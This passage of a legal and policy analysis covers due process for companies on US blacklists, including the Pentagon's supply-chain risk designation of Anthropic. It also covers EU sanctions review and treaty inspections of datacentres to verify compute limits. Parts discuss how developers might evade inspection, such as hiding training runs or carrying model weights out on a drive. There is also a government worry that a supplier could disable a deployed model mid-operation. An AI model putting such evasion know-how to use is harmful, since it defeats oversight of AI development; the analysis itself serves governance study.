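A company with enough ties must also show that the government has taken something from it. Under the *stigma-plus* doctrine, the company must show that its reputation was damaged and that it either lost a legal right that others have or was largely shut out of its line of business. The doctrine goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to sell to a named woman. An Entity listing is rather similar, since it publicly names a company and restricts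 what others may sell to it. The government would reply that nobody has a right to buy American exports.

### How much of the evidence can a company see?

The D.C. Circuit set out the minimum due process in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a naval training area. On the advice of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The court held that Ralls owned property under state law, so before taking that property the government had to tell the company what it planned, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls had no right to see classified evidence, and the court didn't review whether the wind farms were a threat.

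In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, accepted that Treasury could use secret evidence to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity over alleged links to terrorism. But the court found that Treasury should have reduced the unfairness where it could, perhaps by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. Treasury had also told the charity only one of its three reasons for the designation. The charity still stayed on the list because the court was confident that a better procedure would not have changed the decision.

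That last step makes procedural rights much less valuable, because a company can hardly explain how it would have rebutted evidence it never saw. The D.C. Circuit took a different view in August 2026 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. Circuit Judge Garcia (2026) held for a unanimous panel that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, its unclassified evidence before listing the company. The court would not assume that Hesai's answer would have made no difference.

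### Why lawsuits over the Entity List usually fail

Courts can normally overturn an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act if the evidence doesn't support it or the reasoning is arbitrary, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from that review. *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022) showed the effects of this exemption. Commerce had listed Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, and Esquel argued that the export law didn't allow listings for human rights abuses.

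The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. Because ordinary review was unavailable, Esquel had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. It couldn't, partly because the statute mentions human rights as an aim of foreign policy.

This test does little to correct factual mistakes. Suppose Commerce listed a compute provider because an analyst had attributed a power reading to the wrong building. The listing would be baseless, but Commerce would not have broken any clear prohibition. The provider could ask the committee that listed it to reconsider. If it had American ties, it could also sue under the Constitution, which the exemption probably doesn't prevent. Otherwise, no court would review the power reading.

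### Xiaomi and Luokung won, Hesai and DJI lost, and then the appeals came

Courts apply ordinary review to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so judges have examined the evidence behind listings. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington suspended the listings of the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung, and the government then dropped both. The law then covered companies that the Chinese military or government owned or controlled, or that were "affiliated" with them. The judge read "affiliated" to mean something close to control. The Pentagon had based its case against Xiaomi mainly on the company's investment in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from a state body.

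Hesai and DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, lost in the same court in 2025. By then the Pentagon was using a newer law, section 1260H, which also covers "military-civil fusion contributors". These include companies that knowingly receive Chinese government help through technology programmes linked to military planning, so the Pentagon no longer had to prove anything like control.

The government also had somewhat better evidence. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), the judge relied partly on an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a state company founded to supply electronics to the military. DJI had official recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", which brings subsidies and tax breaks. Although 1,636 centres held that recognition, it fits the new definition.

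Both companies appealed, and both did better on appeal than in the lower court. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that DJI had received government help. The Pentagon had also concluded that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it had redacted its entire explanation. The lower court had upheld that conclusion using evidence from elsewhere in the record. The D.C. Circuit reversed that part because a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The lower court may now read the classified version and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of it.

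DJI lost its due process claim four days before the same judge ruled for Hesai on the same issue. The outcomes differed because the companies made different arguments. Hesai argued that the listing barred it from certain federal contracts, grants and loans, which was enough even though it hadn't named a contract it wanted. DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it was still the market leader.

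Hesai and DJI both remain on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon had published a new list in June 2026 that included both companies, and the court left Hesai's earlier listing in force while the Pentagon reconsiders. McNabb (2026) notes in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* that DJI stays listed. Hesai's ruling came 930 days after its first listing, enough time for fifteen consecutive 60-day training runs.

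A company can seek faster relief by asking for a preliminary injunction, as Xiaomi did. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec obtained one on 7 August 2026, after the court found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Companies can therefore still win on the evidence under the broader law.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is the best test of how these protections work for an American AI company. Most of the undisputed facts are in Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the company had top-secret clearance after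 18 months of vetting. Its contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

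The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions, which is why there were two lawsuits.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | National security systems | Wider range of government technology |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
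| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

#### The government's case

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions, had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its model in one operation. In a later statement, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

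By the time of the appeal, the government was relying mainly on trust. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a real prospect of new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Two of the judges stressed that the Pentagon can't see inside a model or fully predict what it will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. (Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.)

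This is a reasonable worry. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will be available, and a contract dispute mid-operation could be dangerous. Refusing to renew Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have been enough, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the Pentagon.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answered that it can't do what the memo warned about. It hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. After that, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Its two restrictions were only written terms. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

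Anthropic made two constitutional claims. It said that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no notice or chance to respond before the designation. The government's conduct gave Anthropic's case some support. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to the company's chief executive about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

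#### Two courts, opposite results

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and in August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found unlawful retaliation, because the announcements included attacks on the company's views and the measures went far beyond what any risk to military systems justified. Section 3252 doesn't let the Pentagon stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. The Pentagon had also admitted procedural errors. Anthropic lost a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

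The judge's due process ruling is especially useful for compute enforcement because it shows how notice can let a company correct a mistaken claim. The memo's main technical claim was that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected this in a letter, and the government stopped defending the claim once the case was in court.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation, but the court refused. Its April order compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk. In September Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges gave the statute's word "manipulate" its dictionary sense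 of skilfully operating or controlling something, so Anthropic's conduct mattered regardless of its motive.

Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law targeted "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She thought the majority's reading would make any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable a supply-chain risk. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case, agrees with her. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's words point to a narrower purpose than the dictionary does.

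The different definitions explain part of the conflict, because it is harder to call an American supplier an "adversary" than to say that it might "manipulate" a product. But the D.C. Circuit also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the definitions don't explain that finding. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which other judges of the same court had said five weeks earlier that national security alone doesn't justify skipping notice. The government could answer that section 4713 has its own exception for urgent cases, and that the country was at war.

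On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are weak support for this forecast, since courts refuse most such petitions. In the other case, the government has appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit.

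For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon work but may use it for other customers. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, agencies will be able to use this list against American companies more easily, because they won't have to prove hostile intent. A hidden training run alone still wouldn't be enough to list a company.

### The EU's standard after *Kadi*

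European courts examine the facts much more closely. In 2001 the United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without telling him why. In *Kadi* (2008) the EU's Court of Justice held that it must protect fundamental rights even when the EU is carrying out a UN decision. The EU could freeze his assets without warning, because the freeze depended on surprise, but it had to give reasons promptly afterwards so that he could defend himself. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could give its reasons, and the EU listed him again with a summary of them.

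The second judgment, in 2013, set the standard of proof. The reasons must be detailed and specific enough for the person to answer them. The authorities must then substantiate at least one reason that is enough by itself to support the listing. The court found that the authorities hadn't proved any of the allegations against Kadi.

Suppose the EU created sanctions for compute breaches and listed a developer for exceeding a cap, hiding chips and obstructing inspectors. An allegation that the developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at a named site between March and May would be specific enough, while an allegation that its activities threaten public security would be too vague. If the authorities could prove only the obstruction, the listing would still stand, provided the sanctions law made obstruction a sufficient ground.

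Secret evidence is harder to use in the EU system. Judges can read material that the listed company can't, and they decide whether a summary would be fair. If the authorities won't show the material to the judges either, the court has to decide without it. An intelligence agency might therefore have to choose between protecting a source inside a datacentre and keeping the company on the list.

Foreign companies can bring these cases even without an office in the EU, so the Singaporean provider would have a better chance of a hearing in Luxembourg than in Washington. But it might wait a long time, as Kadi did. His final judgment came almost 12 years after his first listing, when the UN had already removed him from its list.

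### Would a warning let the company escape?

The main argument for listing a company first and explaining later is that a company with notice can move its money or chips, or hide who owns it. In *Hesai*, the Pentagon said that companies might spin off assets or conceal their ownership. Judges sometimes accept this argument. In 1974 the US Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. But Garcia wanted the Pentagon to explain why warning Hesai in particular would create this risk. The Pentagon didn't have a good explanation, since Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list.

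In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have let an Iranian bank respond before cutting it off from Britain's financial sector. The majority found that the Treasury had no good practical reason for not doing so.

The argument is strongest for bank accounts, which a company can empty in minutes. For chips, it depends on what the company could do with the time a warning gives it. Suppose the foreign provider with 20,000 H100s has another 5,000 on order. If a warning let it take delivery before the listing, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 117 days instead of 147. That speedup matters, but a temporary stop on deliveries would prevent it just as well as an immediate listing that lasts for years.

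The government could impose the stop without warning and send the company its reasons and the unclassified evidence the same day. The company might have two weeks to answer, and a judge could rule within 30 days, after which the stop would lapse unless the evidence justified a longer listing. Companies can already appeal Commerce's temporary denial orders through a similar process, which allows ten working days for an administrative law judge's recommendation and five more for a decision. However, a senior Commerce official makes that decision, so a compute law should give it to a court.

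A prompt hearing would matter most to companies listed by mistake. If two innocent providers each waited as long as Hesai did for a ruling, they would spend a total of 1,860 days under restrictions. Hearings within 30 days would reduce that to 60 days, assuming the judge decided both cases correctly. A judge might also lift the restrictions on a guilty provider, so the government would need most of its evidence ready before imposing them.

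The temporary stop wouldn't prevent a company from transferring chips it already has to a new owner or another country, and an Entity listing doesn't reliably prevent that either. The order could forbid such transfers, but officials would need the local government's help to check compliance.

When the evidence is classified, the best remedy available is probably a lawyer with a security clearance. The lawyer can point out that a satellite image shows the wrong building or that two reports came from the same informant, but usually can't discuss the evidence with the client. If the evidence is a power reading, only the company's engineers may know that they were testing the cooling system that week. So the company should at least know the site and the dates. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case about detained terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights similarly held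 that a security-cleared advocate can't make up for allegations too general for the suspect to answer.

### Getting off a list

A company can also accept the government's terms instead of suing. Treasury's rules let a listed company submit evidence or propose changes such as replacing directors or selling shares. The Russian aluminium producer Rusal got off Treasury's list this way in January 2019, nine months after its listing. Treasury's real target, the oligarch Oleg Deripaska, gave up control of Rusal's parent company, which also agreed to detailed reporting and audits.

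In 2018 Commerce made a similar bargain with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that it had cut off from American suppliers for breaking an earlier settlement. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted a Commerce-chosen compliance team for ten years. Such a deal could be more useful to a compute regulator than the original sanction, because a company that wanted chips again might consent to inspections that American law cannot impose on a datacentre abroad.

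The danger is that an innocent company would accept the same terms because it couldn't afford to wait for a court, especially as companies can't force Commerce or Treasury to answer a removal request by a set date.

EU listings, unlike Entity List designations, normally lapse after six or twelve months unless the member states renew them, and one government can usually block a renewal. Governments renew most listings, but they must show the company any new evidence before doing so, and the company can challenge each renewal as a new decision.

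Money is the remedy companies are least likely to get. In the United States, a company that wins usually gets a new decision or its removal from the list, but no compensation for lost business. The EU's courts can award damages, but they rarely do, and the amounts are small. Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian engineering company that the Council had listed without evidence, asked for more than €7 million and was awarded €50,000 for damage to its reputation.

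## Could international inspectors enter private datacentres?

International inspectors could enter a private datacentre if its country had joined a treaty allowing inspections and had passed a law requiring the owner to admit them. No AI treaty allows this yet, but foreign officials have inspected privately owned chemical plants since 1997, including plants in the United States. A treaty would also fill a gap in national powers, because EU officials can't enter a building in Texas, and US officials can check a foreign datacentre only if the host government cooperates.

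### What inspectors may do under existing treaties

| System | What inspectors may do | Minimum notice | Private sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (expired) | Count warheads on a missile they choose; read serial numbers | 32 hours | No |
| IAEA safeguards | Check declared nuclear material; install seals and cameras | Varies | Yes |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Visit other places; take environmental samples | 24 hours, or 2 if already on site | Yes |
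| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine | Check declared plants | Usually 48 or 120 hours | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge | Investigate a suspected breach anywhere in a member state | 12 hours before arriving in the country | Yes |

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side to make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host country could keep covered. This let them check the number of warheads without seeing their design. A compute inspector might similarly want to count chips without learning what they run.

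New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the presidents of the three countries agreed in November to hold talks on nuclear risks, but that their statement contained no steps towards limits. New START is a limited precedent for datacentres because it covered only military sites in two countries with similar arsenals.

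The IAEA is a better model for continuous monitoring. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. The agency has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in place, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which makes it easier to look for undeclared activities.

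Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to produce a model agreement on inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would settle its inspection rules in 2040.

### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because many of the chemicals it controls have ordinary industrial uses. Inspectors have to enter commercial factories and check what the owners make there, just as datacentre inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out 241 industry inspections in 2019.

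Routine inspections don't imply suspicion. Plants handling the more dangerous commercial chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. Most others get 120 hours' notice and a one-day visit. Government officials escort the inspectors. In a guide, India's National Authority CWC tells these escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up the inspectors' doubts.

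Two days' notice would weaken an inspection of a datacentre more than it weakens one of a chemical plant. Traces of a banned chemical can survive cleaning, but a stopped training run may leave no evidence unless a meter was recording it.

### How a challenge inspection works

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in the other's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse (treaty text in US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls challenge inspections the most significant aspect of the convention.

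The accused state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspection team lands, but inspectors can wait much longer to get inside. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists deadlines that give the following timetable for an undeclared site if the team lands 12 hours after notice.

| Hours after notice | Latest time for each step |
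|---|---|
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 120 | The inspectors get access inside |

Most of the extra time is for disputes over where the perimeter runs. Inspectors should be inside a declared commercial plant within about 39 hours.

A five-day delay would be tolerable when looking for missing or hidden chips. Moving 8,000 H100s means moving 1,000 servers that weigh more than 100 kilograms each, and inspectors may check trucks as they leave. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a pocket-sized drive. An AI treaty that copied these rules would be fairly good at preventing the removal of hardware but very bad at stopping someone from taking a model.

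The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it hard to block an inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop one it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking it requires the votes of three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and can consider making it pay some of the costs.

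No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 27 years. A state that requests one must provide the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors find nothing after five days, the accused state can claim innocence. The accuser may also fear a retaliatory request. When governments accused Syria of chemical attacks, the OPCW instead sent a special fact-finding mission with Syria's agreement. The power to demand inspections may still have deterred some cheating, but its record is weak evidence that states would use a similar power over datacentres.

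### Managed access

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which means they negotiate with the host over what they may see and start with the least intrusive methods. The host can protect unrelated secrets, but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides complies with the rules. Some of the permitted measures would work well in a datacentre, but one would defeat the inspection.

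| At a chemical plant | At a datacentre |
|---|---|
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Have a sealed meter report only whether the chips are training |
| Let inspectors choose a share of the buildings | Let them choose racks at random |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Let one inspector read the job logs |
| Log off computers and turn off data displays | Unusable, because the computers are what the inspectors came to check |

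An AI treaty would therefore need its own list. It could forbid the host from shutting down or disconnecting the declared chips once notice arrives. It could also give inspectors a fixed set of readings and, in return, let the host keep everything else covered.

### The American law on foreign inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention tells states to give inspectors as much access as their constitutions permit. In the United States, under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can seek an administrative warrant, which is based on a neutral inspection plan and is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. For a challenge inspection without consent, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

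Another country's suspicion is enough to start a challenge inspection under the treaty, but it may not be enough for an American judge to issue a warrant. If the judge refused, the United States would still have to offer another way of settling the question, such as records or a partial visit. Scheduled and random visits under administrative warrants would mostly avoid this problem.

Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal. The 1998 act set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 a day, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. Blocking inspectors throughout a 60-day training run would therefore cost up to $1.5 million in civil penalties, about 1% of the cost of renting the chips in the earlier example.

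Australia's law has some features that would suit datacentres (Australian Government, 2014). It provides for telephone warrants and agreements tailored to particular facilities. It also makes interfering with monitoring equipment a separate offence, which would be useful wherever a regulator relied on sealed meters.

The American act also tries to reassure companies. An FBI agent accompanies the international team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not attend, so the owner need not fear that those agencies will use the visit to look for other offences. Samples may not go to laboratories abroad.

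International inspectors are generally immune from lawsuits, but if one leaks a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for damages or for a taking of its property. The government must then try to recover the money from those responsible, and the act provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly help to leak American business secrets. An AI developer would struggle to prove a leak, however, because a competitor that adopts the same training method may have discovered it independently.

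The act's one dangerous exception lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention lets states protect sensitive things during an inspection, but not refuse it altogether. Several frontier developers do military work, so the same clause in an AI law could exempt the sites that matter most. Other governments would probably demand the same exception.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

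The most detailed plan for international inspectors in datacentres is a treaty drafted in 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each operation would count at least once, regardless of number format, so a developer could not halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

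Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and list the cluster's chips. Large datacentres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries would update their lists at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

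Operators of declared sites would accept continuous verification by inspectors, cameras, power readings, reruns of declared work or features in the chips. If a technical body set up by the treaty decided that these methods couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost the 50,000-chip Texas site $2.4 million a day. The articles on verification and disputes provide no compensation for the owner if the body was wrong.

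Continuous verification is essential at such low thresholds. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, the Texas site would pass 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours. The draft also allows challenge inspections with access within 24 hours, but these would come too late at that site. They make more sense for small, undeclared clusters. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about 29 days to reach the limit, so inspectors might arrive before then.

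#### Who decides that a country has cheated

An Executive Council would decide whether a country had broken the agreement. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and it would act by consensus. Either country could also veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off chips.

Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the approval of every council member, whereas under the OPCW's chemical weapons rule it goes ahead unless 31 members object. China could therefore stop an inspection of a Chinese datacentre, and the United States could stop one of an American datacentre. Each could apparently also block a finding that it had cheated. Copying the OPCW rule wouldn't be enough, because it excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote, which might leave nobody to vote on a council of two. The council would need more members, which the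 draft allows.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster, and that the US and China would insist on checking each other independently anyway. Their draft therefore gives both countries everything the technical body learns and protects their use of satellites and other intelligence. This would help each country detect a breach, but it wouldn't give inspectors a right to enter over a veto.

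An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. It also has a say in choosing the team for a challenge inspection, and can complain if another country misuses its right to respond. The dispute article gives it no right to see the evidence, no hearing before a neutral judge and no appeal. An accused company would have even less protection, because only states can use the procedure.

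The draft also presumes bad intent, because it treats any unauthorised development that exceeds its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A developer that made an arithmetical error near 10^24 FLOP would therefore start out facing the most serious accusation in the treaty. The rule is this strict because MIRI's researchers think a single superintelligence could kill everyone. It would be fairer to use the presumption only to justify pausing the chips while someone checks the calculation.

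If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. A country with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could take such action without waiting for the council. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and the attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop. The council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could probably veto criticism of its own strike.

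The draft treaty would allow strikes on countries that had never joined it. A treaty can't take away a non-member's rights, and the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be dangerous enough to justify acting first. Many international lawyers would reject that argument for a training run whose result nobody can predict.

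### Spies and trade secrets

Governments have good reason to suspect foreign inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The OPCW reduces the risk of spying by keeping nationals of the accusing and accused states off challenge teams, although the accuser may ask to send an observer. MIRI's draft would do the opposite and put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's datacentres. But it bars the people who approve a training run from removing data or storage devices, and it allows more automated checks at sensitive sites.

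A better compromise might be to use inspectors from third countries, with instruments that American and Chinese engineers had both examined. If an instrument sends out only a yes or a no, a spy could learn little from it. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the instruments after the examination.

Companies can also prevent an inspection system from being created. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectorate. The American chemical industry, by contrast, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped develop its inspection rules.

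AI developers could follow either example, depending on what inspectors want to see. Checking for a large training run is like testing for a listed chemical, because the inspector looks for one thing and can ignore the rest. But MIRI's draft would also make developers submit all the code and data for monitored runs, so inspectors could confirm that the runs used only approved methods. Developers would probably fight that as hard as the drug companies fought biological inspections.

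Belfield proposes a much narrower visit. Inspectors would go only to the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with their remote monitoring, which wouldn't require reading any code.

How much of a site inspectors must see depends on the threshold. With 32 chips to a rack, the Texas site has about 1,560 racks. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in a year would use about 16% of them, so 18 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing the tampering. A run of 10^24 FLOP over 60 days would need only 16 racks, and inspectors would have to check about 270, or 17% of the site, for the same chance. The method therefore protects secrets much better under a high threshold. It also needs inspectors who can recognise tampering and reliable monitors in the chips, which don't yet exist at scale.

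### Governments that refuse

In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea after intelligence suggested that the country had hidden plutonium. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never visited the sites, but other governments took the refusal as a warning that something was wrong. An AI treaty should make refusing an inspection a breach in itself, so that nobody has to prove what was in the datacentre.

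The prospect of losing access to chips would give a country that refuses inspections a reason to reconsider. Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met an international agency's standards. Because chips become outdated quickly, a country can't stockpile enough to stay competitive for long. The threat of losing access could work well on a country that buys all its chips abroad. It would be less effective against China, which is building its own supply chain, and could hardly be used against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

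Belfield therefore thought in 2024 that an agency of US allies that excluded China was more likely. Relations have been inconsistent since then. The White House said that a joint dialogue would meet by November 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A few days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had dismissed wider cooperation. He and Xi Jinping agreed in November to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Allowing foreign inspectors into datacentres would be a far bigger concession than that agreement.

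### Chinese law and foreign investigators

A Chinese company that helps an American inspector could break Chinese law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. A 2018 law has a similar rule for foreign criminal cases. China also broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, which could easily include a datacentre's logs. If the US Commerce Department demanded logs from a provider in Shanghai, the provider might have to choose between being listed by the US and being penalised by China.

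These laws are less of an obstacle to a treaty, because they mostly forbid cooperation without the government's approval. If China joined, it could approve access to a defined set of records in advance. China already lets OPCW inspectors visit its chemical plants.

Accounting provides another precedent. For years, China kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have forced those companies off US stock exchanges if the inspections stayed blocked. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and more than 30 American inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks. The American regulator announced that it had received complete access. The threat worked because China wanted its companies to stay listed. The inspections also took place away from the companies' own premises, which wouldn't work for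 chips because they have to be counted where they are.

### Punishing the country or the company

A treaty binds governments, so the response to a violation usually targets the state first. In 2021, for example, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. A ban on chip sales to a country would hurt it much more, but would also punish every honest compute provider there. Sanctions on a company are more precise, but they achieve little if its government is running a secret project or can transfer the chips to another company.

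| | Sanctions on a state | Sanctions on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A government that hides a project or turns inspectors away | A company that breaks a rule its government is trying to enforce |
| Who else suffers | Every chip buyer in the country | Customers, lenders and business partners |
| How they end | Negotiation or another vote | A request for removal, sometimes with an independent review |

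The UN Security Council can impose both kinds, and its decisions bind all member states. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Once a sanctions programme exists, a committee of the same 15 countries decides which people and companies to list. A government proposes a name and gives its reasons, and the committee normally adds the name if no member objects within a set period, often ten working days.

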